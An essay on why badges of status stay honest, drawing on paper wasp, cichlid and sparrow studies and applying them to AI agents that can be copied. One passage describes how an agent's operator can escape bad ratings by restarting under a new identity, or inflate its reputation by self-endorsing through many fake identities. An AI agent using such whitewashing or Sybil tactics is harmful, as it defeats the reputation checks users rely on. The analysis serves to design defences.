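# Punished badges and disposable identities: can status markers stay honest among copyable AI agents?

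## Conventional markers, punishment and identity

Many animals have markings that other members of their species treat as a sign of strength. Male house sparrows, for example, have a black throat bib that varies from bird to bird, and biologists have long treated it as an indicator of fighting ability, though some dispute this. The bib takes few resources to grow, so a weak male with an impressive one could gain food and space without fighting for them. On the usual account, though, bibs are fairly reliable because other sparrows test a bib's owner and attack bluffers.

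People who delegate work to AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks with little supervision) have a similar problem. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) lists the signs a user might rely on when meeting an unfamiliar agent, including a track record, endorsements and a certificate. Punishing agents that display false signs might keep the signs honest, as it seems to among sparrows, but only if the loss stays with the cheater. Unlike a sparrow, an agent can escape the loss by restarting under a new name.

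A marker's bearer is the animal, person or agent that displays it, and a receiver is anyone who reads the marker and acts on it. Honesty is easy to explain when both want the same thing. A lost joey, for example, gains nothing by misleading its mother about where it is. When their interests conflict, bearers have a reason to lie. *Costly signalling theories* (Fraser, 2011) describes the expected result, in which everybody lies, nobody listens and the signal dies out, but many signals survive despite such conflicts.

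### Three ways a signal stays honest

A handicap is a signal that stays honest because making it imposes a burden too heavy for a weak individual to bear. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the idea in 1975, and the peacock's tail became the standard example. A sickly male that grew a large tail would starve or be killed by a predator.

An index is a signal that nobody can fake, because its strength physically depends on the quality it signals. Funnel-web spiders dispute territory by plucking the web, and a small spider cannot shake the web the way a large one does. Plucking takes hardly any energy, so the signal's honesty does not depend on the energy spent.

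A conventional marker is a sign whose form has no necessary link to what it signals, so anyone could produce it with little effort. A marker that signals fighting ability or rank is a badge of status, like the sparrow's bib. Because neither effort nor physical constraint stops a weak bearer from displaying a badge, its honesty depends on social enforcement, that is, on how receivers treat false bearers.

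Biologists use "conventional signal" and "handicap" in different ways. Guilford and Dawkins (1995), in *What Are Conventional Signals*, traced part of the confusion over conventional signals to authors who had used the term for different concepts. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, found several meanings of "handicap" and rejected Zahavi's principle outright. The peacock's train, the standard example, is also doubtful, because *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* reports that the train does not hinder movement and that males with longer trains take off faster. Számadó, Penn and István Zachar have since argued that honesty depends on trade-offs. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains in its summary, *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?*, that a signal is reliable when pretending to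 be better than one is leads to a worse outcome overall, however large or small the burden of the signal itself. The dispute over handicaps matters little for conventional markers, because nobody supposes that the burden of producing them keeps them honest.

### Honest signals can be free if lies are expensive

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed with a deliberately crude model that honesty does not need waste. Bearers differ in quality, q, and each chooses a signal, s. Signalling at or below one's true quality is free, and signalling above it is fatal:

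cost(q, s) = 0 if s ≤ q, and infinite if s > q

Every bearer wants to look better than it is, and every receiver wants an accurate reading. At equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, all bearers signal their true quality and none incurs any cost. Real penalties are finite, but Lachmann and colleagues went on to prove that a smooth cost curve can also keep signals honest. The cost of honest signals can be arbitrarily small, provided that the curve climbs steeply just above the bearer's true quality.

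Receivers can produce a steep curve of this kind when they can check the claim. A peahen that chooses a mate for his genes would discover a deception only much later, through the fate of her offspring, but a sparrow that doubts a rival's bib can test it by coming closer or, at worst, starting a fight. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict conventional signals where interests coincide or where receivers can verify the claim, and costly signals elsewhere. Bachmann, Cortesi and colleagues (2017), in *Real-time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, likewise expect animals to evolve ways of detecting liars only where a receiver can test the sender on the spot.

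Fraser doubts that the rule is general. Gazelles make high leaps when they notice a stalking predator, and the leaps look demanding even though the predator could test the gazelle's speed by giving chase. Nestlings' hunger is hard for a parent to verify, yet loud begging seems to harm them mainly because predators overhear it, not because calling takes effort. He grants that the facts in both cases are contested. The prediction still seems sound as a tendency, and a marker that depends on social enforcement alone strictly requires somebody who can test the claim in time to act on the result.

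Natural selection favours bearers that can grow the same signal with fewer resources, so the burden that keeps a handicap honest tends to shrink. Penalties from receivers have an advantage here, because other animals impose them and the bearer cannot evolve a way to reduce them. But receivers that often misread badges will also draw honest bearers into harmful fights.

### Costs that depend on receivers

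A signal's cost is receiver-dependent when it comes from how others respond to the signal, and receiver-independent when the bearer incurs it whatever others do. Webster, Ligon and Leighton (2018) set out the predictions that follow from each kind of cost in *Social costs are an underappreciated force for honest signalling in animal aggregations*.

| Question | If the cost comes from receivers | If the cost comes from production |
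|---|---|---|
| Can the signal be cheap to produce? | Yes | No, though strong individuals find it relatively cheaper |
| Does it cost anything if nobody sees it? | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Does the cost of production depend on the signal's form? | No, the form is arbitrary | Yes, signals of high quality cost more |
| What happens to bluffers? | They meet disproportionate aggression or other social costs | Their physical condition gets worse |
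| What happens to strong individuals that signal weakness? | Longer or harder fights, or other social costs | They save on production and may end up in better condition |

On the receiver-dependent account, a bluffer faces a potential penalty that becomes real only when receivers attack it, so a bluffer that nobody meets may lose nothing. In a population of mostly honest bearers, receivers seldom need to attack. Measuring how much energy an animal uses on its badge therefore gives little information about what keeps the badge honest. To find out, an experimenter has to create a bluffer and watch how the other animals respond.

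One such test used veiled chameleons, which brighten when they are aggressive and darken when they submit. In an experiment that Webster and colleagues review, Ligon and McGraw altered the animals' colours so that brightness no longer matched behaviour in a contest. The mismatched chameleons suffered more physical aggression than honestly coloured controls. Experiments on the faces of paper wasps gave similar results, and Webster and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence that animals punish a mismatch.

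Receivers' aggression can keep a signal honest even if they don't detect lies. Under the incongruence hypothesis, receivers attack individuals whose behaviour doesn't match their marker. Under the king-of-the-hill hypothesis, they attack any individual that looks strong, and a weak one suffers more from the same treatment. Red-backed fairy-wrens seem to fit the second hypothesis. Males in red and black plumage draw much more aggression than brown males, especially from other red and black males. Some males breed in brown plumage, though they seem able to produce the bright colours. When researchers plucked feathers from brown helpers that had recently obtained a breeding position, about half grew red or black feathers in their place.

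However, few studies have measured whether weak bearers suffer more than strong ones for the same level of signal, and both hypotheses depend on this difference. Webster and colleagues describe social costs as plausible but understudied.

It is also unclear why anyone punishes a bluffer, since attacking one takes time and risks injury. John Maynard Smith and David Harper, whose account of signalling Fraser discusses, thought the punisher's willingness harder to explain than the honesty that follows from it. Fraser answers that a punisher may gain more than it loses, and that ostracism need not be an extra burden, because an animal or a person who avoids known liars is only choosing partners with care. That makes exclusion an attractive punishment, but it works only if others can recognise the liar the next time.

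### When lying pays

An immediate penalty, such as an injury or a seized deposit, is a loss that the bearer takes on the spot and cannot undo by leaving afterwards. A deferred penalty, such as exclusion or a bad rating, is a loss that others impose later because they recognise the bearer, who can therefore escape it by taking a new identity.

The difference fits into a short inequality, which is a simplification made for the present purpose and does not come from any of the works named above. Suppose that a false marker gains its bearer b. Receivers expose the lie with probability p, and the bearer then takes an immediate penalty I and faces a deferred penalty D. A new identity costs c. If D is larger than c, the bearer will drop the old identity and pay for a new one, so it loses at most c of the deferred part. Lying fails to pay only when

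p × (I + min(D, c)) > b

where min(D, c) means whichever of the two is smaller. The quantity c is the entry cost, and it includes everything that a new identity costs: fees, effort, and the poor treatment that newcomers may have to accept while they pay their dues.

Take a lie worth b = 10, a one-in-four chance of exposure (p = 0.25), no immediate penalty and a deferred penalty of 100.

| Case | Immediate penalty I | Deferred loss the bearer cannot escape | Expected loss | Does lying pay? |
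|---|---|---|---|---|
| No escape from the identity | 0 | 100 | 25 | No |
| New identity costs 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.25 | Yes |
| New identity costs 40 | 0 | 40 | 10 | Break-even |
| New identity costs 5, with an immediate penalty | 35 | 5 | 10 | Break-even |

If a liar cannot escape punishment, its expected loss is two and a half times its gain. If it can escape by taking a new identity for c = 5, the expected loss falls to 1.25 and each lie yields 8.75 on average. Lying becomes unprofitable again if c rises above 40, or if I rises above 35 while c stays at 5.

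With c at 5, making exclusion harsher by raising D from 100 to 1,000 changes nothing, because the bearer never stays to suffer it. Better detection does not help enough either. Even if receivers exposed every lie, the expected loss would be 5, only half the gain. A community that relies on bad ratings and exclusion can therefore detect every lie and still fail to deter lying if members can easily replace their identities.

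For an animal, c is effectively prohibitive. An animal has a persistent identity, one it cannot easily drop or replace, so a record or a loss stays attached to it. People come close to this offline. Friedman and Resnick (2001) remark in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that changing identity in ordinary life may involve national governments and cosmetic surgery, while on the internet it may take a few keystrokes.

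Where new identities are easy to obtain, a designer can try to raise either I or c. Under stake and slashing, the bearer lodges a deposit, which the system's operator seizes after proven misconduct. The seizure counts towards I. Under vouching, an existing member or an issuer of identities vouches for a newcomer. This raises c if such backing is hard to obtain a second time, and a voucher who accepts a share of any later penalty has a reason to be careful.

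The inequality assumes that bearers are risk-neutral, covers only one lie at a time, and leaves out penalties imposed on honest bearers by mistake. It also holds b and p fixed, although a bearer with many identities can change both.

### Whitewashing and the Sybil attack

Whitewashing means dropping a punished identity and returning as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. After the group found her out, she turned up in others, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, and was last heard of claiming to be dying of AIDS. In their model, players see only each other's current names, so they can't tell a player who returns under a new name from a real newcomer. Whitewashing is why the inequality uses min(D, c) instead of D.

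In a Sybil attack, one party acts through many identities that others take to be independent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an agent consults a reputation service before dealing with an unfamiliar counterparty. The counterparty has registered many identities and used them to endorse itself. Its score rises, the false endorsements obscure any genuine warnings, and the agent goes ahead. The attack can thus increase b, because a marker with many apparent backers persuades more people, and reduce p, because warnings that would have exposed the lie are harder to notice. It does not depend on a previous punishment, and a party can combine it with whitewashing by preparing spare identities before the first one fails.

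Both are easy for software that its operator can copy. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes identities as essentially free in an open network where an identity is a public key, a string that any computer can generate. A person who takes a new name still has the same face, voice and acquaintances. An agent's abilities lie in a model and its settings, which work equally well under any name, so an operator can, as Hu and colleagues point out, replace a punished agent with an identical instance in seconds. The operator can also run many instances of the same model at once, and *Tempting the Agent* (2026) adds that creating and coordinating their identities can be automated. The person or organisation that runs an agent and keeps its gains is its principal. If others know only the agent's name, the principal can abandon that name, keep the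 money and start again for the price of c.

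## Paper wasps and their facial badges

Webster and colleagues count the faces of *Polistes dominula* among the best evidence for punishment. This European paper wasp, called *Polistes dominulus* in older papers, has also established itself in North America. Mated females come out of hibernation in spring and found nests, alone or in small groups. Females in a group form a hierarchy, and the dominant one produces the vast majority of the offspring, as Green, Leadbeater and colleagues (2013) explain in *Clypeal patterning in the paper wasp Polistes dominulus*. Subordinates reproduce mainly by inheriting her position when she dies. Females that nest together are often unrelated, and each competes with many rivals before she starts a nest, so she regularly has to judge a stranger's strength.

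### What the pattern predicts

A female's badge is on her clypeus, the yellow plate in the middle of her face. Some females have a plain yellow clypeus, while others have black dots, large blotches or wavy bands. Biologists score the patterns by their "brokenness", which Tibbetts, Skaldina and colleagues (2011), in *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps*, call the best predictor of dominance. They reduce a photograph of the clypeus to a grid 60 pixels wide and 30 high, count the black pixels in each column, and take the standard deviation (SD) of the counts:

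brokenness = SD(n₅, n₆, …, n₅₅)

where n is the number of black pixels in a column. They leave out the columns at either edge, where the clypeus is black anyway. A plain yellow face scores zero. A perfectly even black band across the face would also score zero, because every column would contain the same count. The score therefore measures how irregular the black is, not how much of it there is, and separate spots or wavy edges raise it.

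Tibbetts and Dale (2004), in *A socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp*, first described the badge, in wasps from Ithaca, New York. Facial patterns strongly predicted body size and dominance, and wasps with more broken patterns were more likely to win staged fights. The markings also take few resources to produce. Baracchi, Petrocelli and colleagues (2013), in *Facial markings in the hover wasps*, cite Tibbetts and Dale's point that the badge accounts for only about 1% of the pigment in a wasp's body.

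An experiment reviewed in *How does communication evolve?* (Sheehan and Jernigan, 2024) counts against the idea that the facial pattern is an index, a signal physically tied to good condition. Better-fed larvae do develop more broken patterns. But when researchers reared Spanish pupae under controlled conditions, cooler temperatures produced patterns that were far blacker and far more broken, and the patterns had no relation to body size or other measures of quality. A wasp can therefore grow a broken pattern without the strength that goes with it in New York. Sheehan and Jernigan think some factor in early development, such as a hormone, probably influences both the face and later aggression. That would explain how an honest wasp gets the right face, but not why natural selection hasn't favoured weak wasps with the faces of strong ones.

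### Painted faces

Tibbetts and Dale made false badges by dabbing model-aeroplane paint onto some wasps' faces to raise or lower their brokenness, according to *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*, Susan Milius's news report on the study. Other wasps, the sham controls, received paint that did not change their pattern. Tibbetts and Dale then staged contests between pairs of wasps that did not know each other. Among the wasps that became subordinate, those with altered faces received considerably more aggression from the winner than the sham controls did. Both groups wore paint, so the paint itself cannot explain the difference.

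The extra aggression shows that rivals respond to the face, but it could fit either the king-of-the-hill hypothesis, in which rivals attack strong-looking wasps, or the incongruence hypothesis, in which they attack wasps whose faces and behaviour don't match. Discover Magazine reported that painted wasps were harassed whether the paint overstated or understated their ability. This is some evidence for incongruence, because rivals that attacked only strong-looking wasps would have spared the understated ones. But paint changes only the face, and an experimenter has to change the behaviour too to separate the hypotheses properly.

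### Changing the face and the behaviour separately

For *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior* (2010), Tibbetts and Izzo collected nest-founding queens around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and painted some of their faces to look like those in the top quarter of the population. They put a similar amount of paint on the other wasps without changing their facial patterns.

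The researchers changed the wasps' behaviour with methoprene, a chemical that mimics juvenile hormone. Queens with more of this hormone behave more dominantly, and in an earlier experiment treated queens dominated their rivals in 70% of trials. Treating adult wasps does not alter their faces. Each wasp received six doses over two weeks, either of methoprene dissolved in acetone or of acetone alone. Crossing the two kinds of paint with the two kinds of dose gave four groups of about 20 wasps each.

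Each treated wasp then spent two hours with an untreated rival of almost the same weight. All 81 trials were filmed. The two wasps came from sites at least 5 km apart and were housed separately, so they had never met. An observer who did not know which treatment each wasp had received counted mounts, bites and grapples. Mounting also determined which wasp was ranked as dominant, since the dominant wasp climbs onto the other, which crouches and lowers her antennae.

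| Treatment | Aggression received | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Neither raised (control) | Low | Settled and stable |
| Face raised, behaviour unchanged | More than in any other group | More reversals |
| Behaviour raised, face unchanged | About the same as the control | More often unsettled after two hours |
| Both raised | About the same as the control | Settled and stable |

Only the wasps whose faces were altered to signal higher status, but whose behaviour was unchanged, received extra aggression. The dominant and subordinate wasps also changed places in more of their trials, which is unusual once one wasp has submitted. When wasps were made to behave more dominantly but their faces were unchanged, their rivals were less likely to submit, and more trials ended without an established rank. Control pairs that established a rank took 46 minutes on average.

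The wasps with both raised are the most informative group. They had the same kind of strong-looking face as the bluffers, so if receivers attacked every strong-looking wasp, this group should also have received extra aggression. It received no more than controls did, which fits incongruence and counts against the simple king-of-the-hill account, at least for these wasps.

The evidence for this comparison is moderate. If raising the behaviour of painted wasps made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time (p = 0.035). Tibbetts and Izzo compared several pairs of groups, which makes a chance finding more likely, and their statistical test does not correct for this. The evidence for a difference between bluffers and controls was somewhat stronger (p = 0.015). The result would be more convincing if a second laboratory replicated it using the full four-way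 design.

The counts also don't show why the receiver attacks. She might compare face and behaviour and react to the mismatch, or she might simply keep attacking a rival that turns out to be easy to attack, but the bluffer gets bitten either way. Tibbetts and Izzo acknowledge that the thinking behind the aggression is hard to measure.

### Why the receiver attacks

Tibbetts and Izzo argue that receivers attack bluffers for their own benefit. A wasp that punished bluffers for the good of the population would lose out to wasps that left the job to others. Suppose a receiver meets a rival who has a highly broken face but behaves like a weak wasp. If the receiver trusts the face, she submits and accepts a lower rank than she could have had. If she goes on fighting, she finds out how strong the rival is and may outrank her. The bluffer suffers because her rival is testing her, so neither wasp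 needs a motive to punish. This fits Fraser's view that a punisher may gain more than she loses.

The same reasoning explains the unsettled trials. A wasp with a plain face looks beatable, so her rival has reason to keep challenging her even when she fights hard. Understating strength therefore also brings a penalty in the form of longer contests, as Webster and colleagues expect of signals whose penalties come from receivers.

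On this account, a wasp punishes a bluffer when she has something to win by testing the badge. If the prize is too small to justify a fight, she has no reason to test it, and the bluffer may go unpunished.

### When wasps trust the badge

In *Visual signals of status and rival assessment in Polistes dominulus paper wasps*, Tibbetts and Lindsay (2008) let wasps choose between two sugar cubes, each guarded by another wasp. They first tried tethering live guards, but according to Live Science's *Nobody Messes with Black Belts of the Insect World*, this proved very difficult, so they used dead wasps with painted faces. The wasps preferred to feed beside the guard with the less broken facial pattern. Since the guards were dead, their behaviour could not have influenced the choice.

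In *Mutual assessment via visual status signals in Polistes dominulus wasps*, Tibbetts, Mettler and Levy (2009) found that a wasp's choice of rival depended on her own badge as well as the rival's.

A bluffer would have succeeded at guarding a sugar cube. Bluffers would take over if wasps always deferred to a rival's badge, but wasps that tested every rival would gain nothing from reading badges. Tibbetts and Izzo suggest that wasps go by the badge, accurate or not, in brief encounters over things of little value, but challenge and test the rival when the contest is longer or the prize is valuable.

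This makes p, the probability of exposure in the honesty condition, depend on b, the potential gain from the lie. A wasp with a false badge may win many small prizes without being tested, but other wasps test it when the prize is a nest or a high rank. The experiments establish that false badges are punished, but not whether the punishment outweighs the benefits of bluffing over a lifetime. That depends on how often wasps meet in each situation and how many offspring a bluffer loses by being attacked, and the trials did not measure either.

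Tibbetts and Izzo think that context also explains some conflicting results in other animals. In some experiments, animals with exaggerated badges rose in status without being challenged, while in others they were challenged and did not rise. Researchers who study a species in only one situation could easily conclude that receivers always trust its badge or always test it.

### Hormone loss after a fight

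Being attacked can also change a bluffer's body after the attack ends. In *Socially selected ornaments influence hormone titers of signalers and receivers*, Tibbetts, Crocker and Huang (2016) again painted wasps to exaggerate their fighting ability and paired them with untreated rivals of similar size. According to the University of Michigan's *Dishonesty is aggressively punished in the world of paper wasps* (2016), each pair spent two hours in a small Plexiglas box before the researchers drew blood to measure juvenile hormone.

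The bluffers received more aggression than control wasps, and this aggression lowered their juvenile hormone levels immediately after the contest, while their rivals' levels rose. Juvenile hormone is associated with dominance, aggression and fertility in these wasps, so a bluffer may be less likely to win her next fight, and her opponent may be more likely to win hers.

Even a brief drop in the hormone might matter during nest founding, because the hormone affects a queen's rank and her lifetime chances of reproducing. Tibbetts, Crocker and Huang say only that the drop "may have long-term costs". They measured it right after the contest, and the university's account gives no figures on how long the drop lasted or whether the bluffers later produced fewer young.

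### Wasps in Spain and Italy

The contest and choice experiments described so far all used North American wasps, and Tibbetts was an author on all of them. European research has produced different results. Sheehan and Jernigan compare how many wasps have any black on the clypeus and whether the markings work as a badge.

| Population | Wasps with black markings | Evidence for a badge |
|---|---|---|
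| New York and Michigan | 80% or more | Strong |
| Italy | About 40% | Mixed, mostly against |
| Spain | About 20% | None, including in direct replications |

In one of the replications, Jonathan Green and Jeremy Field used Tibbetts and Lindsay's approach to give Spanish wasps the choice between guards. They found no sign that the wasps judged rivals by their faces.

Green and colleagues then tested whether broken facial patterns brought benefits in the wild. They marked 3,133 founding females at three sites near Conil de la Frontera in southern Spain. Between 13% and 26% had spots, depending on the site. Genetic tests on 252 females from 38 shared nests identified which of them had produced the female pupae. If a broken pattern signalled strength, females with more broken patterns should have produced more young, but the average correlation within nests was close to zero (0.03). Brokenness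 also did not predict rank among 97 females or survival among 118.

Some of these measures were rough. Green and colleagues inferred rank from how often a wasp was away from the nest, since low-ranking females forage more. Of the 56 females that nested alone, 47 produced no pupae, which left little variation for a badge to explain. Still, a strong badge should have appeared somewhere in the data, and one result was even the opposite of what was expected, because among wasps with spots, the smaller ones had more broken patterns.

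The Italian results are less clear. Most studies there found no badge, and one that followed laboratory colonies found no link between brokenness and either rank or survival. However, Sheehan and Jernigan describe an experiment in which researchers removed the scent from dead wasps and presented them to females on their nests. The females challenged the wasps with the strongest badges less than those with moderate or weak ones. Italian wasps may therefore be able to use facial markings when scent is missing, without normally relying on them.

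The American results are inconsistent too. Green and colleagues point out that the link between brokenness and body size differs between studies, and that the link with dominance varies from year to year. In the 2011 survey, Tibbetts and colleagues found that larger wasps had facial patterns that were more broken in New York and Italy, but not in Michigan, where Tibbetts and Izzo caught their wasps. The badge therefore probably doesn't signal size in Michigan.

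Green and colleagues also noted that nobody had yet shown a benefit from broken patterns in the wild. *Socially selected ornaments and fitness* (Tibbetts and colleagues, 2015) later reported such a benefit in North America. Wasps with stronger badges survived better, ranked higher and reproduced more, while body weight was not associated with fitness. The disagreement with the Spanish results therefore seems to reflect a difference between populations more than a difference between laboratory and field.

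Climate may account for part of the difference between populations. Wasps from cooler places tend to have more broken facial patterns, and the experiment with Spanish pupae confirms that temperature can produce this effect. Parasites may also contribute. Italian and Hungarian wasps infected with *Xenos*, an insect that lives inside them, have less broken patterns, and the parasite does not infect this species in the United States. Sheehan and Jernigan also suggest that populations differ in how often females nest together. Where strangers seldom need to sort out rank, natural selection may do little to preserve a badge, and it may disappear.

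These findings limit how far the American experiments generalise, but do not make them wrong. A conventional marker works only if receivers treat it as a sign of strength. Where they ignore it, a wasp with a false badge gains nothing and is not punished for it. In Spain, where about four wasps in five have plain faces, a receiver would rarely learn much by comparing them. A useful next test would be in Hungary or around Kherson in Ukraine, where the 2011 survey found facial patterns about as broken as in Michigan.

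### What identity contributes

The rivals in Tibbetts and Izzo's experiment were strangers, so the untreated wasp had no memory of the bluffer and no information about her from other wasps. She needed neither to punish the bluffer, because she could compare the bluffer's face with her behaviour and bite the same wasp that displayed both.

The bluffer cannot escape this penalty by moving among wasps that don't know her, since the rival that punished her didn't know her either. Green and colleagues note that facial patterns stay fixed throughout adult life, so a bluffer that flees one rival shows the same false badge to the next, who can test it again. She also keeps any injury or loss of hormone. An immediate penalty of this kind works without anyone remembering the bearer, but it requires that she cannot exchange her body for another.

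The bluffer must also stay long enough to be punished. A wasp in a closed box cannot leave, but a wild bluffer could fly away at the first bite and lose very little. Green and colleagues doubt more generally that short laboratory fights, with no nest or food to win, resemble competition in the wild. In a fight over a nest, though, a bluffer that leaves early gives up the nest.

In northern populations of *Polistes fuscatus*, a related paper wasp from North America, facial patterns vary greatly and identify individuals rather than signal strength. Tibbetts (2002), in *Visual signals of individual identity in the wasp Polistes fuscatus*, proposed that recognising individuals helps to keep a colony's hierarchy stable. A wasp that remembers who beat her can avoid fighting the same rival again. *P. fuscatus* also learns the faces of its own species faster than other images, including geometric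 patterns and the faces of a related wasp, according to *Seeing life in the teeming world*, a review of how insects and their relatives perceive living things. Baracchi and colleagues found that one species of Asian hover wasp uses facial markings as a badge, while another uses them to recognise familiar individuals.

Tibbetts also painted the faces of *P. fuscatus* wasps. Those with altered patterns received more aggression, while those whose paint left the pattern unchanged did not. The result resembles the one from *P. dominula*, but the paint made a familiar *P. fuscatus* wasp look like a different individual, whereas it made a *P. dominula* wasp look stronger than she was. The *P. dominula* rivals had never met, which matters partly because it rules out a failure to recognise an acquaintance as the cause of the extra aggression.

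The painted *P. fuscatus* wasp is also the closest a wasp comes to taking a new identity. Her nestmates' memory of her no longer protected her, and they were more aggressive towards her than before. That aggression resembles an entry cost in the honesty condition, though the experimenter imposed the new face and the wasp had no bad reputation to escape.

Recognition makes delayed punishment possible. Sheehan and Jernigan report that *P. fuscatus* has robust social memories and can learn about other wasps by watching them interact, so how a wasp treats one rival could affect how a bystander later treats her. But the experiments they describe do not show wasps using this ability to shun known cheats, and a face that only identifies a wasp does not exaggerate her strength.

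Individual recognition also depends on faces that differ. In central Pennsylvania and southern Louisiana, *P. fuscatus* wasps look much more alike, and experiments there found no individual recognition by sight or any other sense. Pennsylvania wasps got better at telling faces apart when researchers reared them with the more varied wasps from Michigan, so experience accounts for at least part of the difference. Without such experience, a Pennsylvania wasp can bite a rival during an encounter but cannot single her out later.

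## Tests in cichlid fish, house sparrows and a simulation

Rivals punish false badges in some populations of one wasp species, but it is unclear how common such punishment is. If it generally keeps easily produced markers honest, other animals should also attack bluffers, and their markers should match their rank. An experiment on a cichlid fish found such attacks. In the house sparrow, however, long the standard textbook example, the match between marker and rank is weak. Experiments on living animals also can't easily show whether punishment would eliminate bluffing from a population over many generations, so researchers have used a computer simulation to study that question.

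### A stripe that changes during a fight

The Princess of Burundi cichlid (*Neolamprologus brichardi*) lives in groups of a dominant breeding pair and up to 25 helpers. Both sexes have a black horizontal stripe on the face. The stripe can pale or darken within seconds because pigment moves inside the skin cells, and the change takes little energy.

Bachmann and colleagues first staged 20 fights to find out what the stripe signals. Each was between two fish of the same sex and similar size, over a territory they could not divide. By the end, the losers' stripes had gone pale and the winners' were dark, but the darkness of the stripe at the start did not predict which fish would win. The stripe therefore shows whether a fish is willing to fight at that moment. Bachmann and colleagues do not count it as a badge of status, because a badge should predict the outcomes of future contests. It is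 still a conventional marker, since a weak fish can darken its stripe as easily as a strong one.

To create false signals, the researchers darkened some stripes, lightened others and gave control fish a sham treatment. They tested each fish twice, with two of the three treatments in random order. Each fish faced a mirror instead of a live rival, and the researchers counted its attacks on its reflection. The reflection always matched the fish in size and strength, so only the stripe differed between treatments.

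If the stripe were a handicap or an index, a dark stripe should deter rivals, and fish with paled stripes should receive the most aggression. If rivals punish unreliable signals, fish with either kind of altered stripe should receive more aggression than fish with natural stripes. Fish with darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls, and fish with paled stripes received 1.5 times as much. Rivals also attacked fish with darkened stripes sooner. These results fit punishment of unreliable signals and count against a simple king-of-the-hill account, which predicts that paling the stripe would reduce aggression.

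The use of a mirror weakens the conclusion, though. A reflection returns every attack and never submits first, so a small difference in the initial reaction could grow into a large one. The altered stripes were also darker or paler than any untreated stripe the researchers measured, so the fish may have reacted to an unusual face. And since a reflection cannot bite, the experiment measured how readily fish attack a false signal but not how much the bluffer suffers.

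Unlike a wasp, a bluffing cichlid can let its stripe fade as soon as a rival challenges it, but the artificial colouring prevented this. A bluffer that backs down quickly might lose much less than the fish in the experiment did. Punishment can deter it only if rivals attack before the stripe fades or keep attacking afterwards.

### The house sparrow's bib

Early studies reported that male house sparrows with larger bibs ranked higher. A later meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies, supported this with a medium-to-large effect, but it included only nine small studies. In *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias*, Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues (2018) pooled 13 published studies and six unpublished ones supplied by members of the team. They also obtained the original data for seven of the published studies,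 so they could analyse those seven consistently.

They took the correlation r between bib size and dominance rank, usually for one group of males at a time, and converted it to a standard scale:

Zr = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On this scale they counted 0.10 as a small effect, 0.31 as medium and 0.55 as large. The average over 85 estimates was 0.23, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) from −0.01 to 0.45. That average corresponds to a correlation of about the same size, so bib size would account for only about 5% of the variation in rank. Most of the interval lies above zero, which makes a weak link more likely than none, but a rival that relied on the bib alone would often misjudge its opponent.

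Even this average may be too high. The unpublished studies, which covered nearly as many males as the published ones, had an average effect of −0.09, effectively zero, while the published average was 0.50 higher. Published effects also shrank over the years, and the average of recent ones was indistinguishable from zero. Both patterns suggest that researchers and journals favoured positive results, especially early on.

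Two standard checks found no evidence of publication bias, which Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues attribute to the small number of estimates and the differences between studies. Some of the unpublished data sets had never been used to test the link between bib size and rank. These are especially informative, because the result could not have influenced the decision whether to publish.

The underlying studies were weak. Half of the estimates came from groups of six birds or fewer, and in a group of six a correlation must exceed about 0.8 to reach conventional statistical significance. If the true correlation were 0.20, a typical published test would detect it only 8.5% of the time. Small studies that reach significance therefore tend to exaggerate the effect. Only three of the 19 studies observed wild birds.

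The meta-analysis also doesn't test enforcement directly, since it measures whether bib size tracks rank, not whether sparrows attack bluffers. Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues found only two experiments on the bib as a status signal, both inconclusive. A weak correlation could mean that bluffers go unpunished, or that sparrows don't treat the bib as a sign of strength, in which case a weak male with a large bib isn't bluffing. *How online misinformation works* (2025) still describes the punishment of misleading sparrow badges as an observed fact, without mentioning the dispute.

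The bib may still signal status between strangers, even if sparrows ignore it once they know each other, because a bird that remembers its rival has better information than a badge can give. Researchers need to record many contests to establish a ranking, and the birds get to know each other in the meantime. Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues had no data to test this explanation, but a study of golden-crowned sparrows offers some support. In *Manipulating badges of status only fools strangers*, Chaine, Shizuka and colleagues altered the birds' gold and black head patches and found that the false badges fooled only strangers.

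A badge's role may also depend on the kind of contest. *Morphological characteristics convey social status signals in captive tree sparrows (Passer montanus)* reports that badge size predicted which tree sparrows dominated others through threats, while bill length predicted which dominated through attacks. This resembles the pattern that Tibbetts and Izzo proposed for wasps, in which rivals rely on the badge in minor encounters and test it in serious ones.

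Receivers' aggression may also harm honest bearers. Among sociable weavers in South Africa, larger bibs go with higher rank. In *Disruptive viability selection on a black plumage trait associated with dominance*, Acker, Grégoire and colleagues (2015) found that birds with small or large bibs survived better than birds with medium-sized ones. They suggest that weavers with similar bibs fight each other more, which would mainly affect birds with medium bibs because these are the most common. However, the evidence is correlational, and when they examined seven periods separately, the pattern was statistically clear in only one.

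### A simulated population of liars

Clark and Kimbrough (2017), in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, built a simulation to test whether punishment alone can eliminate lying. The wasp experiments inspired it, but it was not meant to model wasps. Its simulated individuals have no memory or reputation, so only immediate penalties can affect them.

The simulation starts with 3,000 agents, divided about equally into three castes. High-caste agents begin with 100 units of resources, middle-caste agents with 75 and low-caste agents with 50. Each agent displays a signal that names a caste, and 85% of the signals are initially false. A low-caste agent can lie only by overstating its strength, which Clark and Kimbrough call bluffing. A high-caste agent can lie only by understating its strength, which they call seduction because it may tempt weaker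 rivals into a fight they will lose. Middle-caste agents can do either.

At each step, the program picks two agents at random. One of them is the focal agent, and the encounter proceeds as follows:

1. **Signal.** The focal agent reads its opponent's signal, which may be false.
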